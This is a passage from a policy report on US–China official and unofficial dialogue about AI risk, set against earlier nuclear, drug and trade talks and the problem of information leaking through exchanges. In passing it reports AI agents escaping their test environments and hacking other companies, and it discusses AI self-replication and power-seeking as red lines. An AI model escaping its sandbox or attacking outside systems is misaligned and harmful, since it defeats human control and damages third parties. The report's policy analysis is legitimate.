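The United States has also withdrawn from talks. It called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China because of the Chinese balloon found in US airspace, and it ended its dialogue with Russia on nuclear stability after Russia invaded Ukraine.

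### Nuclear arms control

American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023. Washington proposed a second round with concrete steps to reduce risks. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said Beijing would hold off on further talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). The State Department replied that linking arms control to Taiwan undermined strategic stability.

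Arms sales may not fully explain the suspension. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, pointed to Lin's fuller statement and to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. If Beijing had already decided that the talks were unproductive, the arms sales to Taiwan gave it a respectable reason to stop. Four months after the suspension, Biden and Xi still affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

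Contacts picked up again in 2026. Officials met quietly on the margins of multilateral gatherings to discuss American allegations of Chinese nuclear tests, and by October Washington was pushing for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement repeated the 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing risks. Perhaps more importantly, Xi's own statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

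### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed a great many Americans. Chinese companies first supplied the drug itself and later many of the precursor chemicals traffickers use to make it. China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control in May 2019, after a promise Xi made to Trump in December 2018. Beijing suspended counternarcotics cooperation in August 2022, and Biden and Xi restarted it when they met at Woodside. In September 2026 the White House welcomed Chinese export controls on two more precursors, and both governments pointed to recent arrests, ABC News reported.

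Of all these channels, counternarcotics has the clearest link between a promise at a meeting and an act that outsiders can see, such as a change in the law or an arrest. These acts do not prove that less fentanyl reached the United States. When China imposed legal controls on finished fentanyl, traffickers turned to precursors, and they can switch chemicals again.

### What separates action from statements

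| Channel | Aim | Main output | Under strain | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue and its predecessor, 2006–2016 | Manage the economic relationship, later security as well | Many hundreds of commitments | Met yearly until the governments replaced it in 2017 | Some, often small or hard to trace |
| Maritime consultations, from 1998 | Prevent accidents between ships and aircraft | Rules of conduct in 2014 | No help in 2001; Beijing cancelled meetings in 2022 | Unclear |
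| Defence hotline, from 2008 | Quick contact in a crisis | A line that works technically | No answer in 2009; call refused in 2023 | None visible |
| Nuclear arms control talks, 2023 | Reduce nuclear risks | One meeting | Beijing declined a second round in 2024 | None visible |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | Curb fentanyl and its ingredients | Chinese controls on drugs and chemicals | Beijing suspended it in 2022; restarted after Woodside | Yes, in Chinese law and policing |

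The dialogues that changed conduct produced promises that one government could carry out alone, in calm times, and that outsiders could check, such as adding a chemical to a control list or filing a trade offer by July. The dialogues that achieved little depended on harder steps. Some required a government to reverse a major policy, such as on its exchange rate or the size of its arsenal. The hotline required Beijing to make a quick political decision when Chinese leaders were angriest. If the pattern holds for AI, an exchange of testing methods is more likely to succeed than a promise to answer a hotline.

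Usefulness did not protect a channel. Beijing suspended counternarcotics cooperation even though it had produced results, and perhaps partly because Washington valued them.

The pattern is a hypothesis drawn after the fact from five channels, which are too few to settle much. For a rough calculation, suppose that two of the five count as successes (the S&ED and counternarcotics), that all five are independent, and that every underlying success rate was equally plausible at the outset. The 90% range for the true rate then runs from about 15% to about 73%. The real uncertainty is wider because the cases are not independent, since the Pelosi visit alone disrupted two of them.

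The record would look better if it included the 2014 climate announcement or the 2015 cyber agreement. It may also miss some successes, because a quiet conversation that stops a quarrel may never become public, while an unanswered call makes headlines. Some failures may be missing too, since governments advertise their agreements and seldom publish a list of talks that produced nothing. And China might have taken some of the steps on fentanyl or trade in its own interest, without any dialogue.

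### The objection that talks are only symbolic

Critics have long complained that US–China dialogues produce ceremonies instead of results. After a 2007 round of the Strategic Economic Dialogue (SED), Jamestown Foundation's *After the SED* described a few "trophy deliverables" and no movement on the exchange rate, the issue Congress cared about. In 2010 the writer Joshua Cooper Ramo likened its successor, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), to "an annual parent-teacher conference" and wanted to abandon it. Elizabeth Economy and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted to shrink it and return it to strategic questions. Project 2049 Institute's *China's Emergent Military Aerospace and Commercial Aviation Capabilities* (2010) reported both proposals and saw merit in each.

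The objection is wrong as a general claim, since China did change its drug laws and file its trade offers. But it is usually right about any one meeting, because most rounds of most dialogues ended in statements. A government that enters the AI Dialogue should expect little from a single session and should not give up much to get one.

That is tolerable when a meeting takes a few days of officials' time. It becomes a problem if officials delay other measures because a dialogue is under way, or if the other side demands concessions in exchange for attending.

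### Talks as a bargaining tool

A tougher version of the complaint is that Beijing offers and withdraws talks to win concessions or to delay measures that would hurt it in its competition with the United States. This combines two claims, one about Beijing's intentions and one about whether the tactic works.

There is good evidence that China tries to use talks as leverage. In August 2022 and July 2024, Beijing said it was ending or postponing talks because of American conduct over Taiwan. In 2023 Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, accused China of opening and closing military channels to signal its pleasure or displeasure. China has also used meetings to ask for technology. *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2017), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, reports that at an early round of that dialogue Vice Premier Wang Qishan pressed for a clear timetable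 for easing US export controls on goods with possible military uses.

Evidence of success is weaker. Wang got no agreement at that round. Between the nuclear meeting of November 2023 and Beijing's refusal to hold another, Washington approved four arms packages for Taiwan worth just over $1 billion, so the prospect of more talks did not stop the sales. Beijing did better on fentanyl. In October 2025, in return for Chinese promises to curb precursors, Trump halved a 20% tariff he had imposed over the drug. Since he had created the tariff as leverage, the cut can be seen as a gain for China or as a US success in using the tariff to obtain those promises.

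For AI, the most important concession is access to chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would let it close the AI gap. McGuire would hold a narrow safety dialogue while tightening export controls, so that the United States could settle on its own rules and then push China to adopt them. The news site Domino Theory set out that argument in May 2026, along with two opposing ones. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group expects tighter restrictions to make technical dialogue harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact.

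On 16 November 2026, in the week of the Shenzhen summit and on the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. The new rule, which took effect immediately, requires data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify the end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It also added licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of diversion.

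Three days later Xi met Trump anyway, and they discussed AI. Bessent returned with the understanding on human involvement in military operations and said the restrictions on remote access would stay. This time Washington tightened its controls and kept the talks, as McGuire recommends. Triolo would not have expected that to go smoothly. If the separate AI session planned for November did not take place, the chip rule is one possible reason, though the Chinese protests against the rule did not mention the AI Dialogue.

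Some support for the objection emerged the same week. Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Trump was speculating about a subordinate's motives, and the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. But if Trump was right, the US delayed a measure to keep relations calm, without Beijing having to ask.

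When officials quietly shelve a restriction to protect talks, the harm is hard to see because nobody announces the decision. One precaution is to schedule decisions on chip controls without regard to the next meeting. Beijing may walk out in response, but if Washington can't accept that risk, Beijing already has some leverage over it.

### The Chinese complaint

Chinese officials have a similar complaint about Washington, that it uses dialogue to press its demands while it adds restrictions. The foreign ministry called the November chip rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, asked Washington to return to consultation and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according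 to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The part about restrictions is clearly true. It is harder to tell whether the rule broke an understanding, because neither ministry specified which understanding it meant. The White House has not publicly promised to freeze chip controls in return for the AI Dialogue. Beijing may be treating a general agreement to keep relations steady as such a promise.

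The older dialogues give some support to the complaint about pressing demands. GAO counted 184 Chinese commitments in the parallel trade commission from 2004 onwards, and 76% of them involved China alone. The figure shows how much of the commission's work consisted of asking China to change, but not which side gave more, because GAO left out promises that only the United States had made. McGuire's proposal to write American rules first and then push China to adopt them also comes close to what Chinese officials say they fear.

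A Chinese official who expects this will come to a meeting prepared to resist, and may treat a request for technical information as one more demand. American negotiators could reduce the suspicion by offering something themselves, such as an account of how a US institute tests models. They could also say at the start that they will not bargain over chip controls, which would at least prevent a later quarrel about what the presidents had understood.

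### Early signs of a ritual

A dialogue can continue for years after it has stopped achieving anything. The earlier dialogues suggest some warning signs that an official could look for after two or three rounds.

- The same promise comes back in the same words. Repetition by itself is harmless. In the S&ED the two sides promised to negotiate an investment treaty every year, but each version was more specific than the last. China's repeated affirmation that it would follow accepted principles for state investment funds is closer to the warning sign.
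- Promises carry no dates. In the S&ED more than four in five trade and investment commitments had none.
- Nobody can say what happened to the last set of promises. If officials need to search several reports to find out, they are probably not using the answer to plan the next meeting.
- Staff handle greetings and test calls promptly but pass every difficult question upwards, where it disappears. A test call about an invented but embarrassing incident would reveal more than a routine check of the line.
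- The agenda grows while the results do not. Ramo's complaint about the S&ED was that it had become too large and too slow to deal with anything urgent.
- Officials praise the frank exchange of views and announce a few small items that they could have agreed by email.
- A promised round passes without a public account of whether it took place. The AI Dialogue's November round already fits this description.

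## Whether talks change how officials understand AI risk

Supporters of talks often hope that officials who meet foreign experts will come home with a different view of the danger, so that even a round without an agreement might prove useful years later. Such a change is harder to see than a kept promise. There is a theory of how it happens and one famous case from the Cold War, but the evidence for AI is much thinner.

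### From experts to policy

Political scientists call the experts in this account an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. Unlike lobbyists, they would withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs about causes.

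Applied to two rival governments, the mechanism runs roughly as follows.

1. Experts agree on what the problem is and what causes it.
2. Officials face a problem they don't understand, and its outcome depends on what other states do. It often takes a crisis or shock before they ask for help.
3. The experts explain the problem. Officials adopt their terms and may come to see their country's interests differently.
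4. Some of the experts gain advisory or government posts, and their ideas become part of routine work.
5. Officials in one country persuade those in the other, or experts do so through their own contacts abroad, and the two policies move closer together.

The process can fail at any step. Haas acknowledges that officials sometimes seek advice only to justify a policy they already want, and to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. Learning can also discourage cooperation. With international commodity agreements, new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed. A Chinese or American official who learns more about frontier AI could likewise conclude that racing would benefit their country.

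### Pugwash and the missile defence treaty

*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler 1992) traces how American ideas about arms control reached Moscow. Around 1960 a loose group of American strategists and scientists worked out a theory of how rivals could limit weapons without trusting each other. One conclusion was that missile defences could make both countries less safe. If one side built interceptors, the other would add warheads to overwhelm them. In a crisis, the side with interceptors might also be tempted to strike first, because its interceptors would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

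Soviet and Western scientists began meeting in 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, an unofficial forum on nuclear dangers. In conversations in 1964, the Americans argued against missile defences and proposed a treaty to limit them. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to change their government's mind. A smaller Soviet–American group, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, continued the discussion until 1975. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) concludes that the two forums helped the Americans bring about a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

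In Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista notes that the Soviet scientists did not at first accept the logic of deterrence behind the American argument. It is much harder to show that, once persuaded, they went on to persuade the Kremlin. The Soviet Union paraded what looked like an interceptor system in November 1964, after the conversations had begun, and in June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending such systems to President Lyndon Johnson. By then Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was making the case against them to Kosygin in person, so the Soviet leaders no longer depended on scientists to hear it.

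Adler lists other reasons the Soviets had to sign, including the American lead in technology, the wish to lock in parity, better relations with the West and savings for the civilian economy. Soviet interest in arms control had already grown after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which fits Haas's point about shocks. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters made it serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. If so, the signatures do not prove that both sides had come to share one theory.

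In September 1972, Millionshchikov reported to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on what Pugwash had achieved. A presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, lists six agreements that he traced to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty. But he had reason to emphasize Pugwash's achievements, since he led the Soviet Pugwash group and, as Evangelista points out, was seeking continued government support for it.

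Historians still disagree about how much Pugwash mattered. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Russian archives and interviews, concludes that networks like it at times played a crucial role by supplying ideas and information to a closed society. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) is more cautious, saying that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but that many of the records are still classified. The wider research doesn't help much. Most of it consists of single case studies of scientists, according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), and scholars are more likely to choose a treaty to study than a conference that led nowhere.

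The scientists probably made a limit on missile defences easier to imagine and negotiate once Soviet leaders had other reasons to want one. But Soviet leaders accepted the argument about missile defences without accepting everything the Americans thought followed from it. NIPP (2021), published by an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says that opponents of missile defence had promised that American restraint would end further Soviet missile deployments, and that it did not.

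### The unofficial AI dialogues

The closest counterpart to the Doty group is the Track 2 dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander say that it helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in 2024, but they give no evidence. They also describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but other accounts show a broader agenda that included misuse, global governance and export controls.

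The dialogue's participants claim less for it. In their conversation for Brookings, Edelman said that unofficial talks could never have more access than official ones and could at best contribute better ideas. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who also takes part, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The officials do not seem to have made much use of any preparation the unofficial dialogue had provided.

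The dialogue is more likely to have influenced the subject of the 2026 talks. That year Brookings published a report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors, and in May Bessent announced that the two governments would work on the same problem. But in April the American company Anthropic had given Claude Mythos, a model that raised fears of AI-assisted hacking, a limited release. Mythos may have led officials to look for a response that the experts had already prepared. That would fit Haas's theory well, but nobody has shown that Bessent or his staff used the experts' work.

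The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy itself without human approval or seek power. In a framework published six months later, China's national cybersecurity standards committee warned that AI systems could replicate themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans.

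The similarity and timing make this the most suggestive evidence that these dialogues influenced Chinese policy, but it is still weak. Researchers had been writing about self-replication and power-seeking in English for years, and American evaluators had tested GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself before the first dialogue in October 2023. The committee's drafters could have found the terms without speaking to anyone who had been at the Beijing meeting. A draft or interview linking the two texts would make the case much stronger.

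There are many other channels, including 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to a count by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cited that count in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Kimmel also asked seven former American officials and six people from Track 2 or AI safety work to rate 12 subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but it suggests that the experts have yet to convince even people on their own side who have negotiated with China.

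### Did the talks change official language?

Xi's calls in September and November 2026 for AI to remain under human control are weak evidence that the talks changed Chinese officials' views, because China had taken this position before the Geneva meeting. Its ethical norms for AI used almost the same words in September 2021, and its Global AI Governance Initiative repeated them in October 2023. American officials had also recognized the risk before the meeting. Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed the ability to evade human control among the dangers of powerful models.

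The gap in official talks between late 2024 and May 2026 offers a rough test of whether official dialogue is the main source of concern about AI risk. If it were, concern should have faded during the gap. In Washington it did at first. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration put much more stress on winning the race. Then Mythos appeared, and by early May 2026 the administration was considering a government review of new models before release, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The two governments had not yet resumed their talks, so official dialogue cannot explain the change.

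Something similar happened in China. Before the May summit, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, had pointed to updated guidance from an important Chinese technical committee as a sign that China was taking AI risks more seriously. The guidance, which also came out during the gap, publicly and realistically described weaknesses in Chinese models. Unofficial dialogues continued throughout and may have contributed, but they had been running for years without such a marked change in Washington.

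The evidence that later talks changed officials' understanding is no clearer. Runaway agents reached the official agenda in September 2026, after the May agreement to hold a dialogue. But Kimmel notes that between May and September, AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. So far, new models and incidents explain the changes in official concern better than dialogue does. Dialogue could still influence what worried officials decide to do, as it may have done in the 1960s.

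### Who should attend

What officials can learn from talks depends on who attends. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a May 2026 commentary from an American think tank, says that Beijing sent "non-technical representatives" from its foreign ministry to the talks under Biden, and that this greatly limited their substance. But Geopolitechs reports that the delegation in Geneva, led by the foreign ministry, also included the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

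Both accounts describe the same meeting, since the Biden-era AI talks held only one session. R Street correctly identifies who led the delegation but is wrong about who was in it. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024) supports the longer list, noting that the meeting made room for agencies that govern AI. R Street may still have a point about expertise, since regulators are not necessarily engineers and none of these accounts covers how much the ministries' staff knew about frontier models or whether they spoke.

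Beijing chose its delegation's leader from the department that handles relations with North America, not the one that negotiates on arms control and global AI governance. Geopolitechs infers from this that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with the United States. The American leaders, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, specialised in technology and national security, and their side had come to discuss AI risks. This difference in purpose may be part of what Hass meant by different expectations.

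R Street also objects to Treasury's lead in 2026, saying that the department "has no business" setting technical norms for AI safety. This is a fair objection to letting Bessent's staff write such norms, but a weaker one to having Bessent head the delegation, because someone has to take ideas to the president.

| Delegates | What they bring | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats | Authority to speak for the government; skill in preparing an agenda | Knowledge of how developers test models |
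| Economic officials | Easy access to the president | Technical knowledge; time free from trade disputes |
| Safety institute staff | Experience of testing models themselves | Political weight |
| Company scientists | The best knowledge of the newest models | Authority to commit a government; independence from their employer |

Company scientists are the hardest participants to decide on, because they know the most but their knowledge includes secrets a rival would want. American chief executives can also argue with the White House in public, but according to Project Syndicate, since Beijing's crackdown on its technology sector in 2021 and 2022, Chinese company heads have had little say in national policy and few dare to contradict it. They would probably repeat the official position.

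Safety institute staff seem best suited to do most of the talking, under a leader the president listens to, because they can discuss a test in detail and then change how their own government runs it. Companies could contribute without joining the talks. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask for public comments beforehand, as it did for the new Board of Trade. Preparation would still be necessary, since even the best scientists would have struggled in Geneva if the two sides had come to discuss different things.

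### Why the lessons may not last

When officials leave, they take what they have learned with them, as happened on the American side after Geneva. The revoked executive order shows how quickly a new administration can discard the previous one's conclusions. Unofficial dialogues have more continuity. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has continued under three American administrations, so it can brief new officials on what their predecessors discussed.

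Chinese suspicion is a bigger problem. Project Syndicate reported in 2024 that many Chinese experts on AI governance saw the American position as disingenuous, or as a "gambit to lock China into second place". To them the risks seemed abstract or distant, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. In *Triumph or Procrastination* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University finds the same belief after the September summit and adds that Beijing is optimistic about managing near-term AI risks by itself. Kimmel mentions a Chinese state-media article that accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

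A Chinese official can understand the technology, believe that loss of control is a real danger, and still suspect that Washington is using the issue to hold China back. American officials have given some grounds for this suspicion by raising safety concerns while tightening controls on chips. Explaining the danger further will not help much if Chinese officials doubt American motives.

The Soviet scientists had similar reasons for doubt, but two differences from the AI case help explain why the Americans could persuade them. First, the American scientists also wanted limits on their own country's missile defences, which made their argument hard to dismiss as a trick. Adler cites an estimate by the strategist Herman Kahn that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed the American system. Second, the Soviet Union was approaching nuclear parity, so a freeze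 would not have left it far behind. China is behind in AI, and Kimmel sees a closer parallel in its present nuclear policy, where Beijing appears to be racing for parity before it negotiates limits. American experts may therefore be more convincing if they propose testing American models first and discuss exchanging methods in ways that don't affect which country is ahead.

Bresnick thinks the best outcome for now is for each country to come to understand the other's position on AI safety. This goal is more modest and more realistic than persuasion. If officials know why Beijing distrusts a proposal, they can at least write a better one.

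### What real learning would look like

Public language is a poor guide to whether talks have changed how officials understand AI risk, because officials can repeat a phrase without agreeing on its meaning. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such terms can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of evidence matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that talks have changed how a ministry thinks. A public statement about human control might be 90% likely if they have and 70% likely if they have not, since such statements are easy to make. Seeing one would raise the observer's estimate only to about 36%. Suppose instead that the ministry orders developers to run an unusual test that the other side had described at a meeting. If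 such an order is 20% likely when talks have changed the ministry's thinking and 2% likely when they have not, the estimate would rise from 30% to about 81%.

This second kind of evidence would be the most useful. Internal guidance might define loss of control in terms that the ministry had not used before the talks. New testing rules might match the other country's methods in details that alarm over a new model could not explain by itself. To rule out coincidence, researchers would need to follow Haas's advice: trace what the experts did, compare officials who had contact with them to those who did not, and ask what the government would have done anyway.

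Another sign that talks had changed how officials understand AI risk would be if each government created a team to study AI incidents, with its own staff and budget. Such a team could preserve what delegates learned after they moved to other jobs. Domestic pressure alone could also lead a government to create one, so the best evidence would be whether its staff use information from the other side.

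## What talks could give away, and what they could reveal

The most useful information to come out of talks is often something a rival could exploit, but a delegation that shares nothing will probably learn little in return.

### How information leaks

Strategic information can leak in at least five ways.

- Test results. A score shows a rival what a model can do, and the method behind the score may be worth more. Testers use elicitation techniques, which draw the best possible performance out of a model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks. The country that is behind gains most from such techniques. That one is public, as are many scores from the British and American government institutes, but developers have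 reason to keep newer techniques private.
- Incident reports. An honest report shows which safeguard failed and how long the operators took to notice. Anyone planning an attack gains, whichever country leads in AI. Public incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies have kept quiet.
- Safety methods that also improve performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. This makes models more useful as well as safer. The method has been public for years, but a country that lacked a newer one would gain from hearing about it.
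- Questions. If American officials keep asking about one Chinese company, their hosts can guess what worries Washington and perhaps what its spies have found. The listener gains. Speeches and published tests already reveal a government's general worries, though rarely the specific ones.
- Delegates who know more than they may say. A scientist can let something slip, or go silent at a revealing moment. The host's intelligence service also learns whom to approach later. Published papers already identify many researchers, but not what they are working on now.

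Some of the most sensitive information is about a country's infrastructure rather than AI. Experts need to know that infrastructure in detail to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to it.

### When no middle ground exists

Arms control has the same difficulty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that promises not to arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to arm itself, than to keep the deal (the security requirement).

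The minimum level of monitoring depends on the temptation to cheat. Let *r* be the probability that a secret build-up succeeds within a given period, and *q* the probability that monitoring detects it. *R* is the reward for compliance, which a cheat loses on discovery. *G* is the gain from arming successfully instead of getting caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state keeps its promise only if

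(*r* + *q*(1 − *r*)) × *R* ≥ *rG* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, either because the build-up succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitors catch it first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. With the invented values *R* = 5, *G* = 20 and *k* = 1, monitoring must catch at least 50% of secret build-ups if *r* is 20%, and at least about 73% if *r* is 25%.

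Now suppose that inspections intrusive enough to catch more than 65% would also expose the state to attack.

```
Chance that monitoring catches a secret build-up

Slower build-up: agreement possible between 50% and 65%
0% ----------- 50% ======= 65% ----------------- 100%
               enough to   unsafe above
               reassure    this point

Faster build-up: no agreement possible
0% ----------------------- 65% xxxx 73% --------- 100%
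                           unsafe   enough to
                           above    reassure
```

Inspections can expose other secrets kept at the same site, which limits how much inspection a state will accept. If inspectors could see only the forbidden activity, that limit would disappear, and the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman expect the risk of exposing other secrets to be worst in closed states and for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods. Warships are therefore easier to limit than cyber weapons, and frontier AI seems closer to cyber weapons.

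Their historical cases fit the theory. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its programmes, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. The two political scientists chose these cases themselves, and each involved other obstacles too. Still, the Iraqi case suggests that a state's refusal to open up isn't always proof of guilt.

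The theory concerns agreements to limit arms, and the AI Dialogue has produced none. The minimum disclosure matters only when a government plans to rely on what it hears. Officials who only want to compare views can disclose far less than a treaty would require, and at worst they will learn little from the meeting.

### Sharing nuclear weapon locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive facts about the weapons.

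Later administrations were more reluctant. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided against sharing the technology with China, and after 2001 the Bush administration withheld it from Pakistan. Officials feared that explaining the locks would reveal too much about American warheads. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought this was nonsense and wanted every country that acquired nuclear weapons to get help locking them.

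There is also the strategic objection that a government confident in its locks may feel able to spread its weapons among more units or keep them at higher readiness. But a rival may do that anyway, and then its neighbours are safer if the weapons have locks.

Officials can apply the same test to AI by asking whether they can explain a safety technique without describing the system it protects. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a reliable way to stop a model from copying or improving itself without human approval might pass. If AI safeguards become as hard to separate from the rest of the system as later nuclear locks were, they will be easier to share early than late.

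### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists have had two periods of contact. In the 1980s, when both countries were aligned against the Soviet Union, the US Department of Energy authorised visits with no specific purpose beyond learning about China's programme, which the Americans knew little about. The visits ended after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989.

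In 1994 the US government began planning a more structured programme, the Arms Control Technical Exchange. It wanted China to join a ban on nuclear tests and worried that Chinese organisations were supplying Pakistan's weapons programme. The academy responsible for China's nuclear weapons accepted the proposal in 1995. *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), includes a detailed account by Marco Di Capua, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

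The organisers expected spying, and their list of risks included the chance that the Chinese academy would use the meetings to identify technologies and experts to target. A group from several departments and the White House approved every subject: the protection of nuclear materials, atmospheric science, monitoring technology, verification of a test ban and, later, export controls. Chinese visitors entered classified areas only for courtesy calls on a laboratory's director. Counterintelligence officers briefed the American scientists before each trip and questioned them afterwards. In China the Americans travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese.

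The programme had funding for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories. Its main product was a demonstration of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, held near Beijing in July 1998. The two sides also wrote a bilingual handbook, held workshops and planned joint work on detecting nuclear tests by their seismic waves.

That work never began. In *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), known as the Cox Report, a House select committee accused China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads. The committee described a 20-year effort to collect information through espionage, open publications and "extensive interactions" with scientists from the weapons laboratories. Some of its conclusions came out in January 1999, four months before the public version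 of the report. In February a Chinese institute postponed the seismic work. A senior Chinese arms control official then cancelled a visit to an American laboratory, saying his presence would inflame passions further.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its programme. But the analysts could not determine how much of China's progress came from spying, how much from contact with scientists, and how much from publications, media leaks or its own research. An intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that experts did not know whether the secrets had got out in documents or through careless remarks at conferences.

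The Stanford critics object that the Cox Report contains no evidence of a leak through the exchanges. They add that the committee turned to nuclear weapons only in its last two months and gave them 35 of about 900 pages. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, complains that the committee did not try to weigh the losses against the benefits.

Di Capua co-wrote the programme's handbook, so he is not a neutral witness. A presidential advisory board also condemned the laboratories' poor security that year. But the dates support his side. The CIA obtained its main evidence of the warhead thefts, a secret Chinese document, in 1995, before most of the programme's technical work, which took place in 1997 and 1998. The information in that document more plausibly came from the looser visits of the 1980s, though nobody has shown that it did.

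Careful controls may have kept the secrets safe, but the programme still ended after Congress became suspicious of it. Officials planning AI exchanges could copy those controls and brief sceptical members of Congress on the approved subjects before the first meeting.

### Which safety subjects leak least

Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 co-authors, most of them at Western universities and research institutes, asked which kinds of AI safety research would be least risky for rivals to share. For each of four areas, they considered whether cooperation could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets unrelated to AI, or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm. Their judgements are qualitative.

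| Research area | Examples | Main dangers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to check claims about computing power or training data | Exposure of hardware and security systems; a hidden flaw that lets a partner fake compliance | Less challenging |
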